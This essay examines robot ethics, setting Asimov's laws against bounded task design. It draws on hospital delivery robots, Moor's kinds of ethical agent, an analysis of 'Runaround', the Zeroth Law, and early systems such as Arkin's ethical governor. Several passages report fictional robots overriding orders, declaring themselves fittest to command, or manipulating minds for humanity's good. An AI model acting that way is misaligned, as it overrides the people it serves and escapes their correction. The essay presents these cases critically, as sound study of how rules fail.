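# Robot Ethics: Rules Such as Asimov's Laws or Bounded Task Design

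## The question and the terms it is argued in

Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics that covers how robots should behave and what the people who design, sell and use them owe to everyone else. One of its oldest questions is whether a robot should be given moral rules and apply them itself. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov made that idea famous in the 1940s with his three laws of robotics, and philosophers and engineers have since defended more careful versions. Others think people should give a robot a limited job in a limited setting and settle the moral questions themselves before they switch it on.

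### A robot and a patient on the floor

Hospital delivery robots make a good test case because they are ordinary. AAMC's *Robots make the rounds* describes one named Luke, at MedStar Washington Hospital Center. Staff load it with hundreds of medications, and it drives to programmed destinations, using dozens of sensors to avoid the walls. It calls the lift by signalling its control system, and when it arrives it messages someone to unload it. If something blocks its way, it plays the message "Please step aside". The hospital's six robots made 13,800 stops in the first half of 2019. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) lists new robot routes in Florida and in Indiana, where one medical assistant used to make 10 to 15 trips a day carrying specimens.

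Suppose such a robot turns a corner at night and finds a patient lying across the corridor. Saying "Please step aside" won't help. What should the robot's makers have done to prepare for this?

Someone who wants moral rules in the robot would have its makers equip it to recognise that a person may be hurt, to represent a duty to help, and to weigh that duty against the delivery. Perhaps the robot should stay and call for help. If its drawer holds a drug that another patient needs within minutes, perhaps it should raise the alarm and find a way round. The makers would build the robot to make that decision itself.

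Someone who wants a bounded task would have the makers list "person on the floor" among the foreseeable events and fix the response before the robot entered the hospital. The robot would stop at a set distance, without touching the person or squeezing past, and alert the nurses' station so that a nurse could do the rest. Part of this arrangement already exists. Fraunhofer IML, a German logistics institute, tested a transport robot at a hospital in Münster. The institute's *A Game-Changer for Hospital Logistics* explains that when the robot can't get past an obstacle, it sends an error report to a control station, and a remote operator wearing smart glasses steers it past.

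In the simplest version of the case, the two robots might behave identically. Both stop, and a nurse comes. They differ if the drawer holds the urgent drug, or if the patient says she is fine and wants nobody called. The robot with moral rules then has to work out what to do, while the robot with the bounded task alerts the nurse anyway, unless its makers planned for that case.

### The two views

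The case for giving robots moral rules starts from the limits of foresight. Hundreds of engineers in separate teams may contribute to one machine, and Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) point out in *Why Machine Ethics?* that no single person may understand how the whole machine will respond to new inputs. Engineers cannot specify the right response to a situation that nobody predicted. A multipurpose robot working far from its designers will meet such situations, so it needs some way to assess whether its options are ethically acceptable. Allen and colleagues set aside questions of consciousness and free will and ask only for machines that act as if they were moral agents. They also expect that people could then use robots in places they would otherwise consider too risky. They ask whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid if this delays its owner's errands, and whether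 the owner should get to choose the setting.

The case for a bounded task starts from how people have made other dangerous machines acceptable. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws around small children. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that the remedy has always been to add safety features or limit where people use the machine, rather than teach it ethics. They also distinguish working in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog works among frail people in a care home, and its trainers make it safe and reliable without expecting it to reason about right and wrong. Defenders of bounded tasks would treat a delivery robot the same way. They think its makers should keep it out of any setting where they can't predict what it will do. They want people to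 answer the moral questions about robots in advance, with time to consult, and to be accountable for the answers.

"Bounded task design" is a label for a family of positions, not the name of a school of thought. Supporters believe that a robot should act within limits on task, place, speed, force and authority that people set in advance, and should not do open-ended reasoning about right and wrong. Their reasons differ. Among the critics whom van Wynsberghe and Robbins survey, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson wants robots to remain instruments of the humans who own them, while Amanda Sharkey wants engineers to aim for "safe" machines and stop calling them "ethical". A safety engineer may well build robots this way without any opinion on moral philosophy.

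The moral-rules family is just as mixed, and Asimov's laws are its best-known member. The laws, as the philosopher James Moor reprints them, are ranked. The first says "A robot may not injure a human being" or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the second, "A robot must obey the orders given it by human beings" unless an order conflicts with the First Law. Under the third, a robot "must protect its own existence" unless doing so conflicts with the first two. The clause about inaction applies to the patient on the floor. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor (2009) judges the laws inadequate as a system of ethics, but still finds in Asimov's stories a glimpse of what success in robot ethics would look like.

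### Rules for robots and rules for people

The phrase "robot ethics" is used for two subjects that are easy to confuse. One is the ethical principles that a machine would apply. The other is ethics for the people who make robots, which covers principles that engineers, companies and hospitals should follow but that need not be built into the machine. Allen and colleagues distinguish machine ethics from engineering ethics in this way. In engineering ethics, designers learn to notice the values they build into a product, often unintentionally. In machine ethics, they try to build moral decision-making into the product.

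Whom the rules address is a good clue to which subject someone has in mind. Asimov wrote his laws for the robot. Murphy and Woods (*Beyond Asimov*, 2009) called those laws robot-centric and proposed replacements that remind researchers and developers of their own legal and professional responsibilities.

Bounded task design and ethics for people are not necessarily the same, though. Suppose a hospital adopts a rule that none of its robots may pass a patient in distress. This is a rule for people, but it leaves open how the robots' makers should comply, and they might conclude that the responsible course is to give the robots some moral principles. Defenders of bounded tasks have to show that this conclusion is wrong, and they can't do so just by pointing out that engineers have duties.

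### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Much of the debate uses Moor's classification, which sorts agents by what, if anything, in them counts as ethics.

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them, so nearly every machine qualifies. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan include a plain kettle, since it can burn your hand, but say it makes little sense to call such a thing an "agent".

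An *implicit ethical agent* behaves acceptably, without representing any ethical principle, because its designers addressed safety or security. A cash machine, for example, acts consistently with honesty when it pays out the right sum, but its program contains no principle of honesty.

An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical principles internally and uses them to choose actions in a variety of situations, including ones where the principles conflict. Moor gives Asimov's fictional robots as his example. Formosa and Ryan describe a cruder one, a car that engineers could probably build now. When a crash is inevitable, the car counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because its program treats maximising total happiness as the right thing to do. They add that whether anyone should build such a car is a separate question.

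A *full ethical agent* also makes ethical judgements and can often justify them, but differs in having consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor doubts that robots will become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, and thinks robot ethics can proceed without settling whether they will.

Czyszczoń (2025) was still testing the scheme's usefulness against the European Union's AI Act. The scheme also makes it quick to classify existing robots. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield says that a robot that stops when it detects a person in front of it is an implicit ethical agent. The hospital robots meet that standard. Mercy's *TUG Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a hospital group's page about the same model as Luke, mentions sensors that steer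 it clear of patients, visitors and caregivers.

So the dispute is mostly about whether machines should be more than safe and reliable. Formosa and Ryan note that nobody objects to safe and reliable machines as such, and they read van Wynsberghe and Robbins as wanting only implicit ethical agents. Moor wants explicit ones, and thinks that anyone who aims only for implicit agents is "content with too little". The more ambitious machine is usually called an *artificial moral agent*. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define it as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without real-time human input, and they exclude decisions about safety and security, such as stopping for a pedestrian.

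The boundary between implicit and explicit agents is less firm than these definitions suggest. Moor (2007), in an earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that the difference may sometimes be "only a matter of degree". For example, the corridor robot is an implicit agent if it has a single instruction to stop and send an alert when a person is on the floor, because an engineer did the moral thinking and wrote down the conclusion. If the engineer then adds an exception for urgent drugs, another for patients who decline help, and an order of priority among the exceptions, the program begins to look like a representation of competing moral claims, though it is hard to say which line of code made the difference.

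### Operational and functional morality

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen drew a related distinction between *operational* and *functional morality*. A machine has operational morality when the moral significance of its actions lies entirely with the humans who design and use it. It has functional morality when it can assess moral considerations itself and respond to them without direct instructions. In an interview for Yale Scientific's *Machine Morality*, Wallach placed all technology on two scales, autonomy (what a device has the power to do) and ethical sensitivity (what inputs it can use in making decisions). A hammer has neither. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has just enough autonomy to turn on a furnace.

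One of the magazine's examples is a robot that looks after elderly people, one of whom refuses to take a medicine. This is a moral situation because it sets the patient's freedom against the patient's health, but that doesn't by itself mean the robot must be able to make moral judgments. The designers can anticipate the refusal and program what the robot should do, so the robot still has only operational morality.

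According to *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, the designer of a simple system in a limited context may well be able to foresee every option the system will face. As systems gain autonomy and sensitivity, their possible courses of action become too many for any designer to settle beforehand, and they need functional morality to handle the rest. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach concludes that either engineers must build moral decision-making into autonomous robots or people must stop extending those robots to an ever-broader range of activities.

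A defender of bounded tasks can accept this reasoning and choose the second branch. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins come close to this when they propose handling unpredictable machines by restricting the context in which people use them. Both sides agree that designers should decide what a robot does in the situations they can foresee. For the rest, one side would give the robot moral capacities and the other would keep it out of those situations. The choice depends largely on how much useful work a robot can still do under such limits, which we can't learn from philosophy alone.

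### Three questions, and what a limit is

The two views differ on three questions, and an answer to one does not determine the answers to the others, so the views are not opposite ends of a single scale.

One question is whether moral judgement takes place in the machine as it acts or among people before deployment. The Münster robot adds a third possibility, that a person in a control room judges during operation. Bounded task design allows this, because a limit on a robot's authority can be a requirement to call someone. Allen and colleagues ask whether an agent is still autonomous enough if it hands over to human controllers whenever every option might cause harm. It may be autonomous enough for a hospital that only wants its parcels delivered.

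Instructions also vary in generality, from "prevent harm", which applies to almost anything, to "stop one metre from an obstacle", which applies to very little. General instructions often require the machine to use judgement, but some don't, and some narrow ones do. Formosa and Ryan distinguish general-purpose moral agents from domain-specific ones, such as a system that handles only the ethical issues of war or one that advises doctors on medical ethics. A domain-specific agent still applies moral principles, but within a narrow field. Conversely, "never touch a patient" applies everywhere in the hospital but requires no moral judgement from the robot.

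The debate also concerns who is responsible for the result. Moor thinks a robot that falls short of full ethical agency could be causally responsible for an outcome, but that the sensible reaction would be to repair or reprogram it rather than blame it. Allen and colleagues leave the question of responsibility open. Bounded task design guarantees that responsibility falls on some person or organisation, but determining which one still takes a lot of legal work. If the robot stops as designed and the patient lies there for an hour, the fault might belong to the company that designed the alert, the hospital that left the station unstaffed, or a nurse who ignored the alert.

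Both approaches use rules. Task limits such as "stay on the ground floor", "never exceed walking pace" and "stop and call if the way is blocked" constrain a robot as much as Asimov's laws would. The dispute concerns what the rules contain and whom they address. Asimov's First Law is addressed to the robot, which would have to work out what counts as "harm" in each new case. A speed limit contains a number and is addressed to an engineer, who can ask what the rule is for, object that the number is wrong, and lose a job for ignoring it. The robot can then apply the limit without having to interpret any moral terms.

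A robot with a bounded task may still have a lot to perceive. The rule "Stop and alert a nurse if a person is on the floor" works only if the robot can tell a person from a laundry bag. Fraunhofer IML's engineers gave their robot image recognition for this sort of reason, so that it can recognize a wheelchair rather than just detect an obstacle. Makers who choose a bounded task must solve this problem too, but they don't have to build a machine that can judge how much a patient on the floor matters compared with a late parcel.

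## What Asimov's laws require and where they break down

Asimov wrote his laws for stories, but people still propose them as a specification for real machines. To implement them, an engineer would need to know what program they describe and how a robot running it would behave.

### The laws as a procedure

In *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), an engineer recites all three laws to a colleague. A robot must not injure humans or "through inaction" let them come to harm, must obey humans, and must protect itself. When two laws conflict, the earlier one takes precedence.

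Read literally, the exceptions create a strict ranking, in which a lower law counts only when the higher ones leave a tie. As a procedure, it looks like this:

1. From all the available actions, keep those that lead to the least harm to humans, counting any harm the robot could have prevented.
2. From those, keep the ones that best obey the robot's orders.
3. From those, choose the one that does the robot the least damage.

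Suppose someone orders a hospital robot to deliver a parcel. One corridor is flooded, and in the other the robot would have to roll over a patient's foot. The scores below are invented, and higher scores are worse.

| Action | Harm to humans | Disobedience | Damage to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver through the flooded corridor | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Deliver over the patient's foot | 3 | 0 | 0 |
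| Refuse to deliver | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Step 1 removes the second action and step 2 removes the third, so the robot drives into the water. It would do the same if the damage were 8,000 instead of 8, because only one action remains at step 3.

The procedure is already a generous reading of Asimov's law, which is a prohibition. A robot that may never injure anyone has no permitted action when every option hurts somebody. Choosing the least harm lets it act, and Asimov's robots do seem to reason this way. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, the information technology consultant Roger Clarke (1993) treats the stories as a thought experiment about a design and cites the first of them, in which a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her.

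### Why Speedy runs in circles

"Runaround" takes place on Mercury, where the engineers Powell and Donovan need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not returned, and Donovan's radio tracking shows it circling the pool.

Powell works out why. Each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, and when laws conflict, the robot follows the one with the strongest potential. Speedy's makers had strengthened the Third Law in this model because it was "as expensive as a battleship". Donovan had given the order casually, so the Second Law's potential was unusually weak. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which attacks the iron in the robot's body, and the danger grows as Speedy gets closer. At a certain distance, the potentials of the two laws balance.

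A small model makes this precise. Let the order pull the robot towards the pool with a constant strength a, and let the danger push it away with strength b/r², where r is the distance from the pool. The two are equal when r = √(b/a). With a = 1 and b = 100, that happens at a distance of 10. At 20 the push is only 0.25, so the robot moves in. At 5 the push is 4, so it backs away. From either side it ends up at 10. (The model gives only the distance. A robot at the balance point could just as well stand still, but Powell supposes that the conflict has disordered Speedy's brain and made it act drunk.)

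The engineers' first rescue attempt also fits this model. They throw down oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, and Speedy retreats. This raises b. If b rises to 400, the robot moves out to 20, then drifts back to 10 once the gas disperses. As Powell complains, "we can only change the position of balance". A firmer order would have helped, since raising a to 4 brings the robot in to 5. Powell finally walks out into the deadly sunlight, and the First Law overwhelms the other two, so Speedy carries him to safety. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and the robot returns in 42 minutes.

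A robot that ranked the laws strictly would never have circled. Donovan didn't mention that anyone's life depended on the selenium, so as far as the robot could tell, all its actions tied on harm to humans. Step 2 would keep only the actions most likely to bring back selenium, and step 3 would pick the safest of those. The robot would go to the pool however large b was, and either return with the selenium or corrode on the way. Self-protection can't balance the order at any distance, because the procedure never weighs one against the other.

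So Asimov's robots weigh their laws and do not simply rank them. The Second Law usually overrides the Third because its potential is usually higher. Clarke finds the same thing in the later novels, where robots on some planets have a stronger Third Law and would question an order to destroy themselves. This makes the laws awkward to use as a specification, since the weights determine what the robot does and the text of the laws doesn't include them. A strict ranking needs no weights between the laws, but it would let anyone's careless order destroy a robot worth as much as a battleship, which Speedy's makers had good reason to avoid.

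Clarke classes Speedy's trouble as a deadlock, like that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay. He suggests that a robot should recognise a deadlock and either choose an option arbitrarily or move a short way in any direction and reassess. Moving a short way wouldn't free Speedy, since it would go straight back to 10 from 9 or 11. Choosing one option and sticking to it would free it, and Asimov's later robots do this. Deadlock is probably the easiest of the laws' failures to fix, though it may be the most famous.

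### What counts as harm

Step 1 requires a measure of harm, and the laws don't include one. Physical injury is easier to measure than emotional harm. Clarke describes one of Asimov's stories in which a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth.

Even when physical injury is the only harm considered, the robot has to compare unlike risks. One action might almost certainly bruise somebody, while another has a small chance of killing somebody else. Clarke finds that the stories are inconsistent about which is less harmful. On the question of whose life to save, he quotes a later story's explanation that judging people's talents or usefulness would take so long that the robot would be paralysed, and "so we go by numbers". Counting lives is easy to program, but it is a contested moral position, and a programmer who adopts it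 is adding a rule that the laws don't contain.

A robot can also harm people through ignorance. In another story, a human tells one robot to put a chemical in a glass of milk and a second to serve it. The drinker dies, though neither robot knowingly harmed anyone. One character complains that the First Law, stated accurately, would have to include the words "to its knowledge". Clarke adds that a robot with no training in first aid might move an accident victim and break the person's spine. For the patient on the hospital floor, a robot that had the First Law but knew nothing about spines might do worse than one that stopped and called a nurse.

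Clarke also considers cases such as a dying patient who chooses euthanasia so that surgeons can use the organs to save several other people. Although he is analysing Asimov's laws, he thinks the practical solution is to keep robots out of the operating theatre, which is a limit on their tasks.

### "Through inaction"

Only the "through inaction" clause would oblige a robot to help the patient on the floor, but if the laws are strictly ranked, that clause would also stop the robot from doing almost anything else.

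Suppose a robot has been ordered to deliver a parcel, but could lower the chance of somebody coming to harm by one in a million if it patrolled the corridors looking for people in trouble instead. Step 1 rules out the delivery as the slightly more harmful option before the robot considers its order. Any difference above zero has the same effect, and in a building full of people there will nearly always be some difference, so the Second Law would hardly ever apply. Moor imagined a robot of this kind roaming the world to prevent harm to people. It might well interfere with adults who had chosen to take a risk, an objection that the philosopher Tom Sorell has raised about robots that care for older people.

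Designers could let the robot treat two actions as equally harmful when the difference in harm is below a small limit, so that it could follow orders in choosing between them. But small risks add up. A robot that accepts a risk just under the limit on each of ten thousand errands has accepted almost ten thousand times the limit in total. Its makers would therefore need to decide how much risk is acceptable per errand, and perhaps per year, before they sent it out. The First Law becomes usable only after they have made this decision, which is the kind that defenders of bounded tasks want people to make in advance.

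Makers could keep the clause and add fixed limits, but a robot that ranks preventing harm above those limits will break them whenever it believes someone is in danger. In "Runaround", the mining station has six older robots that cannot move unless a human is riding them, a restriction that Powell thinks the manufacturer added to reassure a nervous public. When Powell walks into the sun, the robot he has just dismounted follows him because he is in danger. It apologises for moving without a rider and ignores his order to stay away. This is only a nuisance in the story, where Powell is waiting for Speedy, but it would be a serious problem for a real manufacturer because the robot may be mistaken about the danger.

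Removing the inaction clause from the First Law doesn't work either, at least for a robot clever enough to plan. Clarke recounts "Little Lost Robot", in which people work in brief and relatively harmless radiation and the robots keep "rescuing" them, so officials order robots without the clause. Such a robot could let go of a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time. Letting go would therefore not break the law, and once the weight was falling, nothing would require the robot to catch it.

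### Whose orders, and who is human

The Second Law requires a robot to obey "human beings" without specifying which ones. Clarke points out that the owner has no special status and that anyone can countermand anyone else's order. He regards this as egalitarian, which it is, but a hospital could hardly operate that way. A visitor could tell a delivery robot to open its drug drawer, and the robot would comply unless it foresaw that somebody would get hurt. Clarke also imagines a burglar telling a robotic security guard to wait, an order that would disable the guard if waiting suspended its other functions.

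Asimov knew about this problem. One of his characters asks whether a robot must obey a child, a criminal, or a decent and intelligent person who doesn't foresee the order's consequences. In the same story, two robots receive a more selective rule, to obey humans who are fit to give orders by "mind, character, and knowledge". They conclude that they are themselves the fittest humans available.

The weakness behind that far-fetched ending is real. The First and Second Laws both depend on the word "human", and a robot can only apply the definition it has. Clarke quotes a novel in which a character realises that the laws might be "whatever those who design robots define them to be". A manufacturer could leave a group of people out of the definition, and its robots would then be free to injure them, even though the wording of the laws had not changed.

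### The Zeroth Law

Asimov's robots eventually notice that the First Law requires them to protect one person even if doing so endangers humanity. In the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, a robot therefore devises a higher law that extends both parts of the First Law from individual people to humanity. Asimov then made the other three laws subordinate to it.

The Zeroth Law adds a step to the procedure before the others, and it has the same fault as the inaction clause, with far more at stake. If killing one innocent person would raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a trillion, a robot that ranks its laws strictly would kill, because any gain for humanity outranks everything below it. With about eight billion people alive, the expected gain is only 0.008 of a life, so even a robot that only counted lives would leave the person alone.

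It would also have to estimate that gain, and nobody knows how. A human roboticist in the novel asks the robot whether it can point to humanity or see an injury to it. Another character remarks that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, while the Zeroth Law deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke thinks the First Law involves plenty of probabilities too, but he agrees that estimates about groups are much harder. In the later novels, robots that accept the Zeroth Law become paternalistic, and one with telepathic powers manipulates people's minds for their own good. In Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026), Kristen French calls the law "essentially a doomsday clause" because robots could use it to justify atrocities in the name of the greater good.

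### Anderson's objection

In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson asks whether people should want a robot that follows Asimov's laws perfectly. She starts from his story "The Bicentennial Man", about Andrew, a household robot that carves wood, earns money and wins its freedom in court, but still has the three laws built in. Some bullies order Andrew to undress and then to take itself apart. It has to obey, because obedience outranks self-protection, and it can't fight back because it might hurt them. A human friend arrives in time to save it.

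Anderson's argument covers two possibilities. The first is that a robot like Andrew has moral standing, meaning that its interests count when others decide how to act. Philosophers have proposed tests for this, such as the capacity to suffer, self-consciousness, or the ability to want the thing one claims a right to. Anderson thinks Andrew meets most of them, if not all, and that laws that enslave such a being are immoral. She accepts that it would be very hard to show that a real robot met any of them. Whatever the robot did, a sceptic could reply that someone had programmed it to do so.

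The second possibility is that the robot has no moral standing. Immanuel Kant believed this about animals, but still condemned cruelty to them because a person who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Anderson applies this to the bullies, who then insult the man who comes to Andrew's rescue. If people get used to abusing machines that resemble humans, they may treat humans worse, so laws that leave a robot defenceless are bad even if the robot doesn't matter. Anderson concludes that the laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whatever the robot's status.

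The argument is stronger on the first possibility than on the second. Whether mistreating robots makes people crueller is an empirical question, and a scene in a story can't answer it. Anderson says that the Kantian argument gets stronger the more a robot resembles a person, so it barely applies to a delivery cart. In a note to the journal version, *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), she also grants that the laws strictly give humans no permission to do anything, since they are rules for robots. A country could adopt them and also make it a crime to torment a robot, which would answer much of the Kantian worry. It wouldn't help with the first possibility, because a robot with moral standing would still have to obey every order it received.

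She and the computer scientist Michael Anderson have proposed replacing the fixed ranking with several duties, any of which can override the others. Their example in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* is a person who breaks a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. A robot built this way would weigh its duties much as Speedy does, so its behavior would depend heavily on how its designers set the weights.

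### What the stories can prove

Clarke draws the most sweeping conclusion, that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. In his view, Asimov began with the idea that rules could do this, and the stories disprove it. When Clarke tried to write down the rules that the robots in the stories must already be following, he kept having to add more. These included a law that a robot may act only if it is subject to the laws, a law that it must perform the duties it was programmed for, and a ban on helping to build any robot without the laws. He also suggested laws about obeying and protecting other robots placed in charge.

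The stories can't establish that much. Asimov needed the laws to go wrong, and he wrote that he was relieved to always find enough ambiguity in their 61 words for another plot. Murphy and Woods, in *Beyond Asimov*, likewise see the stories as tests of how poorly humans and robots cope together when something unexpected happens. Stories written so that the rules fail are good evidence of how rules can fail, but not of how often they would or whether all rules would. Most of the trouble comes from words like "harm" and "human", and Clarke doesn't show that "never exceed walking pace" would go wrong in the same way. Some of his worries do apply to a speed limit, though, because someone still has to check that every robot complies with it and be able to change it when circumstances change.

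The simplest defence of Asimov is that he was writing fiction, not a specification. The first objection in Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* is that the laws are a fictional plot device, and that the plots usually depend on robots that follow the laws and still go wrong. Clarke also calls the laws a very successful literary device. It seems unfair to fault Asimov for these failures when his plots usually needed them.

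A better defence is that the laws name three things every designer cares about. Asimov later compared them to the design of ordinary tools, which should be safe to use, do their job and survive being used. That list is hard to fault, and its order is usually right. A fuse destroys itself to protect the user, and a circuit breaker puts safety ahead of usefulness when it cuts off a working tool.

But designers don't treat the order as strict. A delivery robot would be safest if it never left its charging station, but a hospital that buys one accepts a small risk of collision to get its deliveries made. Clarke similarly says that Asimov's robots could hardly do anything useful if they accepted no risk to humans. Clarke also suggests using the content of the laws as guidelines for the people who design, test and maintain machines. People can argue about these trade-offs and make them in advance.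 That removes much of the difficulty, but it gives up the idea that made the laws famous, of a robot that applies them itself.

### The proposal of September 2026

Asimov's laws still have supporters. On 15 September 2026, during a public argument about whether AI could destroy humanity, the technology investor Tyler Winklevoss posted that Asimov had answered the question of AI safety in the 1940s and that the government didn't need to get involved. "The frontier labs can hardcode Asimov's Laws of Robotics into their models today," he wrote, and asked what they were waiting for.

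Novak (2026) replied in Gizmodo the next day with *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI*. His best example is an AI agent that breaks into a bank and steals billions of dollars. If "injure" means physical injury, the theft breaks none of Asimov's laws, at least until the victims can't buy food. If it includes financial loss, the First Law might also forbid much ordinary business, since high interest rates and rising rents leave people poorer too. A programmer would have to draw a line between these readings, and Asimov didn't say where. Novak also doubts that governments want such laws. Anthropic tried to stop the US military from using its AI for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary blacklisted the company when it refused to drop the restrictions.

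Novak also argues that Winklevoss has missed the point of "Runaround", which is that simple-looking rules are hard to follow. This is fair, but "Runaround" is one of the weaker stories to use against the laws. Speedy's trouble comes from a manufacturer's choice of weights and a casually worded order, and the First Law saves Powell's life. The inaction clause and the meaning of "harm" are much bigger obstacles to what Winklevoss wants.

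French's article in Nautilus, published a week later, describes an alternative from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who would give a machine the sole objective of satisfying human preferences, keep it uncertain about what those are, and have it learn about them by watching what people do. Russell acknowledges that this approach has its own difficulties. French also describes current practice, which only partly resembles Winklevoss's proposal. Companies train chatbots on huge amounts of text and then adjust them using feedback from people or other AI systems. Some also use a loose list of principles to shape what the model learns, along with a few hard rules for especially dangerous subjects.

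Researchers can test how well models follow rules written in English. The word "hardcode" suggests a stricter approach, in which a program calculates the harm from each action and rejects all but the least harmful. To write that program, someone would first have to define harm in a form that a computer could calculate for every situation the machine might face.

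## Robots built to follow ethical rules

Long before robots could take instructions in ordinary English, a few researchers tried to program them to follow ethical rules. Each group chose one kind of situation, defined in logic or numbers what would count as harm there, and built a machine to apply the definition.

### A planner that must not disturb things

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, worried about machines that obey too literally. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), they imagine a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent that deletes irreplaceable files when told to get disk usage below 90%.

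They considered giving the agent a score for every possible state of the world, but it might then have to examine every plan to find the best one. Making it prove that each action was harmless would also take too much computing, so they settled for two kinds of condition that a person writes down and a planning program can check quickly.

The stricter kind is called *dont-disturb*. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that is true when the agent gets its order is still true after each action in the plan. For example, C might be "this file is either on a backup tape or still on the disk". Deleting a file that has no backup would make C false, so the agent may not do it.

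Because the definition refers to the starting state, the agent has no duty to fix a problem that existed when the order came, such as a private file that everyone could already read. It also means that these conditions can never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. But doing nothing can violate Asimov's First Law.

The planner builds its plan one action at a time and checks each new action's effects against the conditions. Suppose an action would delete a paper that has no backup. The planner has four responses to the conflict. It can *disavow* the effect if it was already true at the start, but here the paper still exists. If the effect happens only in certain circumstances, the planner can *confront* it by making sure those circumstances don't arise, but deletion always removes the paper. It can *evade* the effect by copying the paper to tape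 first. Otherwise it must *refuse* the action and look for another way to free some space. If there is no other way, it refuses the order.

The milder kind of condition, *restore*, may become false during the work but should be true again at the end. An agent that unpacks compressed files to search them should compress them again afterwards. If it can't do that and also carry out the order, it should carry out the order. Weld and Etzioni thus strictly ranked dont-disturb conditions above orders, and orders above restore conditions. The planner worked out how to achieve its goal before planning how to clean up, so it might choose a method that left a permanent mess even when a cleaner one was available.

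Weld and Etzioni left out the inaction clause. An agent could in principle apply the same conditions to what other people do, but they guessed that users would find this "extremely annoying". They also feared that the agent would turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it might prevent. The clause causes the same problem in a strict ranking of Asimov's laws.

Their planner also needed complete and correct information about the starting state, a world that nobody else was changing, and actions whose effects it could predict exactly. A computer's file system comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a hospital corridor doesn't.

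### A governor for armed drones

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, chose a field in which lawyers had already written down much of what is forbidden. In 2009, with funding from the US Army, he and two colleagues built a prototype "ethical governor" for military robots. They took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the program that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the program proposes to fire, the governor works through these steps:

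1. It turns sensor and mission data into statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough confidence.
3. It checks the statements against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It looks for a rule that requires an attack. Without one the robot holds its fire, even if nothing forbids firing.
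5. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would do the least damage to bystanders, and blocks the attack if even that is too much for a target of this importance.

The team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral inside a zone where the drone was allowed to attack. The drone's program proposed to fire, and the governor blocked it because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although it calculated that someone in the taxi might die.

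The governor allowed that possible death because of a table in which the researchers rated the importance of targets from 1 to 5 and listed how much harm to bystanders each rating permitted. The convoy was rated 2, which permitted a little. The researchers made up these values, and the blast radius of each weapon, for the demonstration. A real military would have to supply its own. Deciding how many bystanders may die for a convoy is surely the hardest moral question in the scenario, and the governor was not designed to answer it.

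The team also assumed that a robot could tell soldiers from civilians and reliably score its confidence in that judgment. Even with the right rules, the governor would treat a wedding party as a convoy if the sensors identified it as one. Formosa and Ryan describe a later version that could revise its constraints based on the results of its actions, but only by making them stricter. Arkin told Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care.

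### Learning how to weigh duties

A robot that weighs duties instead of ranking them needs a source for the weights. Michael and Susan Anderson proposed deriving them from the judgements of experts. They first applied the idea to MedEthEx, a program that gave advice on dilemmas in medical ethics but didn't act on its own. They then put a similar principle into a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine.

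The robot has three duties: to see that the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm that could come from missing it, and to respect the patient's right to refuse. The Andersons gave a learning program a set of cases in which people had already judged what was right, and the program searched for a general principle that fitted them. The resulting principle, as they report in Scientific American, was that a robot should challenge a patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. All the learning took place at the design stage, and the principle was fixed after that.

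The Andersons programmed it into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could find the patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email an overseer. The overseer, who would usually be a doctor, entered when the dose was due, the most harm and the most loss of benefit that missing it could cause, and how long each would take to develop. The robot used this information to calculate how far it was meeting or violating each duty as time passed.

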